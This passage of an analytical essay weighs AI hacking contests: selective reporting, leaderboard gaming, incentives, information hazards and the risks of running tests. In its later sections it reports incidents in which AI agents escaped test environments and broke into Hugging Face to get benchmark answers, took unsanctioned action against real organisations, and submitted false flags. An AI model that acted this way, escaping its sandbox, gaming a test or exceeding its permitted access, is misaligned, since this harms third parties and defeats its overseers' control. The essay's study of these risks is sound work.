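CAI's developers had a commercial reason to present the results as they did. Their company, Alias Robotics, sells access to alias1, the model that does most of CAI's work. They report that CAI costs 98% less to run with alias1 than with Claude Opus 4.5 alone. The calculation has Claude handle 2% of the work and alias1 handle the rest at a price the paper treats as negligible, so the saving follows from the assumption. To their credit, they warn that optimising agents for CTFs may produce systems that do well in evaluations but lack deeper security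 skills. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people target it.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when entrants to Chatbot Arena can choose which results to publish. Visitors to this website compare answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations do with game results. It is unrelated to Gray Swan's Arena, where people attack models.

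Chatbot Arena let some developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best one's score. Singh and colleagues found that Meta had tested 27 versions privately in the month before it released Llama 4. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models were also on the site.

To measure how much developers gain by submitting several versions of a model and publishing only the best result, researchers secretly submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models in between. Because the copies were identical, the 17-point gap was due to chance, and a developer could have gained those points by publishing only the higher rating. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

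With more copies, the best score is likely to be higher by chance alone. The ratings had margins of error of about 21 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 if these are 95% intervals. By the earlier formula for the best of several independent teams, the best of 27 identical copies would score on average about 21 points above the model's true rating. The gain would be larger if the versions really differed, because the developer would also be picking a better model.

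A contest gives entrants fewer chances to choose which results to report, because they face each new set of challenges only once and can't delete a score from the scoreboard. But a developer could still enter five accounts with different prompts and announce only the best result, or enter twenty contests and write about three.

### Registering entries in advance

Medical researchers deal with a similar problem by registering clinical trials before they start. A contest organiser could ask each AI team to register its account names, model, harness, number of copies, spending limit and planned stopping time. The organiser could keep the details sealed until the event ended, then publish them with every registered result. Singh and colleagues recommend similar rules for Chatbot Arena, including a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of private versions, such as three at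 a time.

Registration would have identified FCT as Claude within days of the contest. If CAI's developers had registered a three-hour run at Cyber Apocalypse, readers could have judged the score as three hours' work, and nobody could have suspected the developers of choosing the cut-off afterwards. A developer that registered five accounts would have to report the results from all five.

Even with this rule, an employee can enter privately with an ordinary subscription, and a developer can rehearse on old challenges and enter only if the rehearsal goes well. Registration may also discourage entrants. Anthropic expected Claude to do badly in the DEF CON qualifier and might not have tried it if it had needed to announce the entry in advance.

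Organisers could test whether the benefit of registration outweighs that drawback. In a series of similar contests, they could randomly choose which ones require registration, then compare how many AI teams enter and how strong they are. They could also check what share of the registered results the entrants publicise themselves. If registration doesn't noticeably reduce the number or strength of teams, and many poor results would otherwise have gone unmentioned, it is worthwhile. If the strongest teams stay away, organisers might do better to reveal names only after a few months.

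### How rivals affect effort

*Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) models two effects of adding entrants to a prize contest. Each extra entrant makes the others less likely to win, so they try less hard. But it also gives the sponsor another chance of an outstanding solution, which matters if the sponsor cares only about the best entry.

Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, used data from TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, to test how the number of rivals affects performance. Programmers had 75 minutes to solve three problems and competed for prizes mainly within virtual rooms of up to 20 people. Every room in a division had the same problems, but room sizes varied because some people signed up and didn't appear. Nearly all rooms had between 15 and 20 competitors.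 The researchers could therefore compare how people did on the same problem with more or fewer rivals, adjusting for skill ratings. The data covered 645 problems and 9,661 cases of one room working on one problem.

The average score was 283 points, and each extra competitor lowered it by about five points but hardly changed the best score in the room. Boudreau and colleagues then separated problems that drew on one area of knowledge, which usually have a standard method, from problems that combined several areas, for which the best approach is uncertain.

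| Effect of one more competitor | One area | Several areas |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the room | −8.1 points | −2.3 points |
| Best score in the room | −5.5 points | +2.2 points |

Adding competitors worsened the best score on standard problems and improved it slightly, by 2.2 points, on uncertain ones. That improvement is small enough to be chance, but the difference between the two kinds of problem probably isn't.

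For AI contests, this suggests that open entry is most useful when challenges need an unfamiliar method. AI vs. Humans fits this, since its challenges were fairly easy and the outside teams added no flags to those Palisade captured. The comparison is loose, because TopCoder measured concentration over 75 minutes, while most of the human effort in an AI contest goes into building the agent beforehand. An agent also isn't discouraged by a long list of rivals, though its developers may decide to spend less on it.

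When more people enter a contest, strong entrants may react differently from weak ones. *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, which corrects errors in Terwiesch and Xu's theory, shows that some experts may work harder because they expect to need a better solution to win. TopCoder's data don't show this clearly. Scores just below the very top fell more than the average did, but Boudreau and colleagues warn that the points system might explain the difference.

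AI contest organisers could copy TopCoder's rooms. If 150 AI teams enter, they could split the teams into ten groups of 15, set every group the same challenges and award a prize in each. Each team would have a realistic chance of winning something, and the organisers would still get the best of 150 attempts.

### Paying for speed

When several teams solve everything, most contests rank them by speed. CAI won the $750 first prize for AI teams at AI vs. Humans because it captured its last flag half an hour before the next agent with the same score.

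Teams can finish challenges faster by running more copies of an agent. If a single copy takes between 20 and 40 minutes to solve a challenge, with every time in that range equally likely, it takes 30 minutes on average. The fastest of five independent copies takes about 23 minutes on average. Because all five run until one succeeds, the team pays for about 117 minutes of computing instead of 30. It spends nearly four times as much to finish seven minutes sooner, without showing that AI can solve anything new.

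BSidesSF 2026 rewarded this kind of spending. A writer at Include Security solved almost every challenge using Claude Code on a $100-a-month subscription, but thought this was far from enough to reach the top ten. The winning agent, Veria Labs' *CTF Agent*, ran up to five models on each challenge and checked for new challenges every five seconds.

Organisers could learn more about what AI can do if they ranked tied teams by how little they spent, or offered a separate prize for each challenge that no AI has solved before. Ranking by spending would require reliable spending records. Separate prizes would encourage teams to work on the hardest challenges, where a new solve is most informative.

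### Do prizes speed up hacking?

A contest could also improve the skill it is meant to measure. DARPA designed AIxCC to improve defensive skills, with prizes of $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million for the top three teams, according to Fortune (2025). The contest produced working tools, and AIxCC's final presentation describes automated patching as available and open-source. If prizes can lead teams to build tools that find and repair flaws, they can presumably also lead teams to build tools that find and exploit them.

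Small contests have already influenced how people build hacking agents. After CAI ran for only part of the Pointer Overflow contest, its developers concluded that it had to run continuously for 48 hours to reach the top places. They improved its ability to recover from errors and save its progress, then won NeuroGrid with it. Veria Labs, which sells agents that find and exploit flaws in companies' systems, built its BSidesSF agent in a weekend and published the code.

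The usual reply is that AI developers and criminals have much stronger motives than a contest prize. Veria Labs won $1,500, far less than a company can earn from a good security product or a criminal from a successful attack. Kimi K3 solved only 33.3% of the tasks in Moonshot's in-house test, and Moonshot didn't need a contest prize to build a much stronger successor. Veria Labs' agent also gets nearly all its ability from commercial models.

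This reply is convincing about models but less so about harnesses, because prize size is a poor guide to how much work people will do. CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on the agent that won them $750, though they also had a product to sell. Lakhani told Xconomy (2009) that people in most competitions spend more than they can win back, because they also care about status, learning and fun. At TopCoder, only about a third of contests had cash prizes, and executives saw little difference in performance between those and the rest. A small contest could therefore attract a lot of skilled work.

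An experiment could separate the effect of contest prizes from general progress. Organisers would randomly choose which types of challenge, such as cryptography or forensics, get prizes for a year. Evaluators would collect the best public harnesses before and after that year and run them all on private tasks with the same older open-weight model, so that improvements in models would not affect the results. If success rose from 30% to 50% on the types with prizes and from 30% to 45% on the others, the prizes would account for roughly five of the 20 percentage points gained. That could be an underestimate, because a harness built for cryptography may also help with forensics. With so few types of challenge, organisers would need to repeat the experiment before trusting such a small difference.

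Investigators could also check whether contests help attackers by looking for code from published contest agents in tools recovered from real attacks. Until someone does this, the most plausible view is that contests speed up the development of harnesses somewhat and hardly affect the models.

### The same incentives in static benchmarks

Static benchmarks give developers more freedom to improve a score without improving the underlying skill. A developer can run a public benchmark privately as often as it likes, adjust the model or harness after each run, and publish only the final score, or no score at all. To show how much tuning can raise a score, Singh and colleagues trained a model on data from Chatbot Arena. As they increased that data's share of the training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of similar questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its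 performance on other tasks improved little.

Developers also decide how much to reveal about their tests. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues object that Google DeepMind's evaluation of Gemini 3 relied entirely on internal benchmarks, and that Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.5 gave neither time limits nor the cost of each solve. Their own paper shows that teams that enter contests can still be selective about which results they emphasize.

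Some events combine a contest with a fixed set of tasks. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025* let entrants use commercial models but threatened to disqualify them if a model had trained on solutions or flags from the competition's dataset. An entrant who uses a model from OpenAI or Anthropic can't check this. The organisers wouldn't need the rule if they used new challenges.

A live contest has the advantage that outsiders write the challenges, set the date and keep the score. Anthropic rightly argues that a few days are too short to improve a model, although developers can spend months preparing for familiar types of challenge. Outside control gives less protection against selective reporting if developers can enter anonymously, because they can then claim only the results they like, much as they can with a benchmark.

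## Information hazards of holding contests and publishing results

Criminals can also read the names, settings and logs that let outsiders check a contest result. How much this helps them depends heavily on what the organisers release, because a winning agent's code is far more useful for an attack than its place on the scoreboard.

### Data, ideas and attention

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable somebody to cause it. An exaggerated contest result can also do harm, but it falls outside this definition because it is false.

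Bostrom distinguishes these hazards partly by the form the information takes. In a data hazard, specific details are dangerous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. In an idea hazard, a general idea is enough to create the danger, and sometimes the mere proof that something is possible leads others to try it. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something that may already be public. Someone who wants to do harm has many options to search through, and singling out the most effective ones shortens the search.

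In "Night Porter", the web address that opens the record for room 0 is harmless because the hotel doesn't exist. If a real booking site had the same missing permission check, its address and the right number would be a data hazard. News that an agent working alone had found this mistake on hundreds of real sites would be an idea hazard, since criminals could start building a similar agent without knowing how the first one worked. An article reminding readers that hotel websites have many such mistakes could be an attention hazard, even though any introduction to web security covers them.

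Bostrom's typology helps to identify harms, but he does not assess how common they are or how they compare with the benefits of information. He also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, because an adversary who notices the concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable. A contest organiser who published every team's log except one would show attackers which team to imitate. Organisers can avoid this by announcing a publication schedule before the contest and applying it to every entry.

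### What organisers could publish

Organisers can release a result in layers, and each has a different balance of benefit and harm.

| Layer | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank or score | Warns officials and companies that AI has improved | Shows attackers which agent is best |
| List of solved challenges | Shows which skills have improved | Shows which kinds of attack AI can automate |
| Costs and settings | Shows who could afford an attack, and how to interpret the score | Helps attackers choose a model and a budget |
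| Transcripts | Let outsiders check for answer lookup and human help | Provide worked examples to copy or train on |
| Agent code | Lets evaluators rerun the agent and defenders use it | Gives attackers a finished tool |
| New flaws in real software | Let maintainers fix them | Give attackers a way into every unpatched copy |

A headline result is enough to prompt a warning. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Just over three weeks later, Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency drew on AISI's assessment of the model in published advice for Australian organisations (ASD, 2026). Zorz reports that in December, after two models had broken into AISI's Zero Energy network, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to revisit their risk assessments. The organisations could act on both warnings without seeing AISI's tasks or the agents' logs.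 The Australian case also shows that a published result can help governments other than the one that paid for the test.

Warnings are more useful when they include costs and basic settings. A company planning its defences needs to know whether a successful attack costs $50 or $50,000, and whether the agent needed one attempt or thirty. Attackers can learn the cost by running an agent themselves, so hiding it protects very little. But exact prompts are part of the method, and organisers should treat them the same way as agent code.

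The public has less immediate need for the other three layers. Someone has to read the transcripts to check that a flag was honestly earned, but the organisers or a few trusted reviewers can do that. Agent code is most useful to evaluators, who can run it on private tasks. Details of a new flaw should go first to the people who can fix it.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing advanced American models. Such tests start with the developers' models, whereas contest entrants often contribute new harnesses. An organiser who withholds a winning harness from the public should therefore still offer it to government evaluators, who might otherwise underestimate what the same model can do.

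### The argument against publishing

The case for keeping contest results secret can be stated as three premises:

1. The results contain information that helps people attack real systems.
2. Attackers don't already have this information and wouldn't soon get it elsewhere.
3. It helps attackers more than it helps defenders.

People who favour publishing can answer the first premise by saying that CTF challenges are artificial. The flag gives access to nothing, and the flaw exists only in a program the organisers wrote. This answer works well for scores and most solutions but poorly for agent code, which can also be used on other targets. Tools from AIxCC, DARPA's contest on open-source software, kept finding flaws after the contest ended. One of them, FuzzingBrain, found 62 in 26 projects, according to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers. This is a benefit if maintainers hear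 about the flaws first, but a criminal could use the same tool to look for them.

Contest supporters can dispute the second premise by arguing that old challenges and their write-ups are already public, and that skilled attackers build their own tools. Bostrom's attention hazard partly answers the point about public material, since a ranking still saves attackers the work of comparing agents themselves. But the saving is small for anyone with money. Tang and colleagues compared twelve combinations of model and harness in the William & Mary contest, and the most successful run cost about $96. If every run had cost that much, the comparison would have cost about $1,150, not counting the work of setting it up.

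The point about skilled attackers doesn't apply to beginners, who can't build a good harness and would gain more from a published one. But they may not need one for easy targets. When RAND gave Claude Code simple prompts with no real security knowledge, it solved every challenge in the set. A contest-winning harness helps most on harder targets, where a commercial product with a simple prompt would fail.

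The third premise is the hardest to judge, because secrecy affects defenders too. In July 2026, Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets, investigated a break-in by an AI agent. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own computers, and reconstructed in hours what would usually have taken days. A rule that kept all hacking agents secret could also leave other defenders without the AI tools they need, while attackers would ignore it.

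Organisers have good reason to publish tools for finding and fixing flaws sooner than tools for exploiting them, though the two share a lot of code. When a maintainer uses a tool to find and repair flaws, one update can protect every user who installs it. The maintainer can usually fix a known flaw without code that exploits it, but that code could help a criminal attack users who haven't updated.

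### How long withholding a method helps

Suppose a team wins a contest with a new method of running agents on a closed model, and the organisers consider keeping the method secret. Criminals would like to use it with an open-weight model, because they can remove the safeguards and nobody can monitor them or cut them off. But they would first need an open model as good as the closed one the winners used.

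AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models lag four to seven months behind the best closed ones. It describes this lag as a short window in which defenders can prepare before the same abilities become available without the same safeguards.

Secrecy lengthens this window only under certain conditions. Somebody else may publish the same method, or later models may become good enough to manage without it. AISI's February 2026 estimate of a doubling time of 4.7 months gives a way to measure how much a method is worth. If the method lets a model complete tasks twice as long, it is worth about 4.7 months of progress in models. The extra delay from secrecy is then

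extra delay = the smaller of g and (r − L), or zero if r is less than L,

where g is the number of months of progress the method is worth, r is the number of months until somebody else publishes it, and L is the lag of the attackers' models. For a method worth 4.7 months, the formula gives these delays:

| Somebody else publishes after | Attackers with the best closed model | Open model, 4-month lag | Open model, 7-month lag |
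|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | none | none |
| 6 months | 4.7 months | 2 months | none |
| 12 months | 4.7 months | 4.7 months | 4.7 months |

Because open models lag behind closed ones, secrecy is less useful against people who rely on open models, who would have to wait anyway. Simple methods may also spread quickly. The big improvement on the *InterCode* challenges took another team five weeks, so keeping that method secret would have gained little or nothing. Secrecy is more useful against criminals who can get round the safeguards on a closed model, because they could use a published method at once.

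The organisers would get the full 4.7 months against users of open models only if they held the method back for about nine to twelve months and nobody else published it in that time. Bostrom makes a similar point about military research, where a leading country may be unable to keep more than about one generation of weapons secret.

The formula assumes that the method works as well with an open model as with a closed one. Weaker models sometimes gain little from a better harness, which would make publishing less risky. But AISI didn't tune its set-up for the open models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly, so a good public harness might shorten the lag. AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

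Withholding the code while publishing a detailed description of it would achieve even less. Veria Labs built its winning BSidesSF agent in a weekend, and a criminal could have a coding agent build a working copy from the description. To keep a method secret, organisers would have to withhold the description too.

### What evaluators and organisers publish now

AISI publishes scores but keeps most of its cyber tasks private. Its comparison of open and closed models gives the number of tasks at each of four difficulty levels, the number of attempts, the token limits and the approximate costs, but not the tasks themselves. Readers can therefore interpret the scores, but developers can't train on the tasks.

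AISI hasn't always worked this way, and it still publishes some of its work. In May 2024, it reported results on public challenges from picoCTF and CSAW (AISI, 2024). The best models solved more than half of the picoCTF tasks. AISI has also released its testing software and dozens of evaluations as open source, according to its list of publications. Most readers get its findings in combined form, through reports such as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released between 2022 and October 2025.

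AIxCC published more code, with DARPA releasing all seven finalists' systems as open source. But for real flaws that nobody had planted, the organisers used coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maintainers privately and gives them time to prepare a fix before publishing the details. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, explains that the organisers verified each real flaw before contacting the maintainers, who already receive many worthless reports. In several cases they sent a patch written by one of the contest systems.

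AIxCC's slides from the final list 18 real flaws, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The systems had produced patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C ones, so publishing everything that day could have exposed users to flaws with no fix ready. AIxCC therefore gave only the totals and said it would release more information once disclosure was complete. OpenSSF later put the number of candidate flaws at 27, which suggests that a count announced on stage is provisional. The same rule on disclosure had applied to the semifinal, where a team found a flaw in SQLite3, a database engine used in billions of devices. DARPA says the team disclosed it responsibly.

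Static benchmarks can be the most open of all. NYU CTF Bench includes the flags in a software package along with the challenges. But not every benchmark does this. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) describes ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks drawn from real flaws in popular software such as the Linux kernel. The agent must turn a reported flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview solved 157 of the tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%).

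At least some of ExploitGym's solutions were private, since OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's database to get them. Secrecy matters more for these solutions than for those of an ordinary CTF. A solution to an ExploitGym task may work on any computer whose owner hasn't installed the relevant update, whereas a solution to "Night Porter" works only on an imaginary hotel. Keeping ExploitGym's solutions private protects those owners as well as the test.

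### Harm from running a test

A test can do harm even if nobody publishes anything. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed that an agent had broken into its systems, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its own models had done it during an internal test on ExploitGym. The models had left the isolated test environment to look for the answers.

OpenAI's later technical report describes the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), also thinks the agent was cheating rather than running amok. This distinction matters for understanding the models but matters little to Hugging Face, which found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, though no evidence of tampering with its public models.

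AISI had its own incident later that month, when agents in a cyber test of seven models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, including an open-source software project. AISI counted 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs. They occurred in nine of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no resulting harm in the real world.

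AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so these figures don't show how often publicly available models would behave this way. It also found that faulty instructions had led some agents to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within its intended limits. This matters for organisers because contests sometimes include broken challenges, and an agent that can't find the intended route may look for others.

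AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October it had tightened its controls on internet access, started monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

The same month, the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which it calls "super intelligence" agents. They include giving an agent access only to what it needs, stating the limits of its task clearly and being able to stop it quickly. After an incident, the organisation should work with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

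In a contest, it isn't obvious who should do all this. The organisers control the targets, but entrants run the agents on their own computers, often overnight. AISI's security staff noticed unusual network traffic and stopped every run within an hour of the alert, but a student running five copies of an agent has no security staff. The student's agent is probably less dangerous, because public models usually have their safeguards on, but there may be nobody watching it.

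picoCTF had milder problems in 2026, when it disqualified some players whose unsupervised agents had submitted false flags from the internet. Some players asked the organisers to have the false flags taken down, Kearns and colleagues report, as though the website were at fault and not the unchecked agent. Kearns and colleagues call this finding preliminary, since it comes from part of the logs and from players' own accounts.

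Organisers can reduce the risk by testing that every challenge is solvable and by naming the systems that agents may attack. They should take particular care to protect their own scoring site and solutions, which are obvious targets for an agent looking for a shortcut. The rules should require entrants to stop an agent that leaves the permitted area and to report what happened. Entrants who report honestly should lose the flag but face no other penalty. The rules also need to cover real flaws that agents find by accident. OpenAI's models found some in another company's software, and OpenAI reported them to that company.

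### Contests in other dangerous skills

Open hacking contests are possible largely because organisers can build a harmless target and check the answer automatically. Some other dangerous skills can be tested the same way. AISI has published the benchmarks SandboxEscapeBench, which tests whether agents can break out of an isolated computing environment, and RepliBench, which tests for signs that a model could copy itself without human help. A contest could use similar tasks, but after the OpenAI incident it would need a second barrier outside the one entrants were trying to cross.

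Contests are much harder to run safely in biology. A CTF organiser can invent a flaw that exists in one program and delete the program afterwards. If contestants were asked how to make a real pathogen more dangerous, a correct answer would work outside the contest, and no software update could fix the problem. The question alone might be an attention hazard, because it would show which step experts consider important. A public leaderboard would reward people for solving that step.

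Evaluators do publish some results on biology. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, AISI's trends report draws on two years of tests in areas including cyber, chemistry and biology. In October 2026, AISI published work on two safeguards. One study examined whether coding agents could re-create published biological AI tools from limited information, which bears on whether restricting access to them works. The other found that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models was effective, but that further training might undo it.

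In an open contest, entrants could rebuild biological software tools that are harmless and already free to download, and a program could compare each version with the original. The results would indicate how well AI can reproduce scientific software but reveal little about laboratory work, so a high score would be weaker evidence of danger than a solved hacking challenge is. Organizers should run tests closer to real misuse in private and publish only general findings.

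The main difficulty with persuasion contests is that the test subjects are people. A contest would reward entrants for changing strangers' opinions, and some would find that misleading people worked better than informing them. The organisers would need participants' consent and would have to correct any false claims afterwards. They could also run the entries themselves and remove any that made false claims, but then the contest would no longer measure the kind of persuasion a dishonest user would want.

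A persuasion contest would also be expensive, because there is no flag to capture that would show an entrant had succeeded. Organisers would have to measure opinions before and after each conversation and compare average shifts across many people. Suppose the shifts, on a 100-point scale, have a standard deviation of 25 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point difference between two entrants at the usual 5% significance level, organisers would need about 2,450 participants per entrant. A contest with ten entrants would need about 24,500 people, whereas a CTF can score an additional agent at almost no cost.

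AISI designed its own large experiments on persuasion and published the results in *Science* in December 2025. The study examines what makes conversational AI persuasive, so it reveals more about how to persuade people than AISI's cyber scores reveal about how to hack. Officials and the public need some of that information to recognise manipulation, but a political campaign could also use it.
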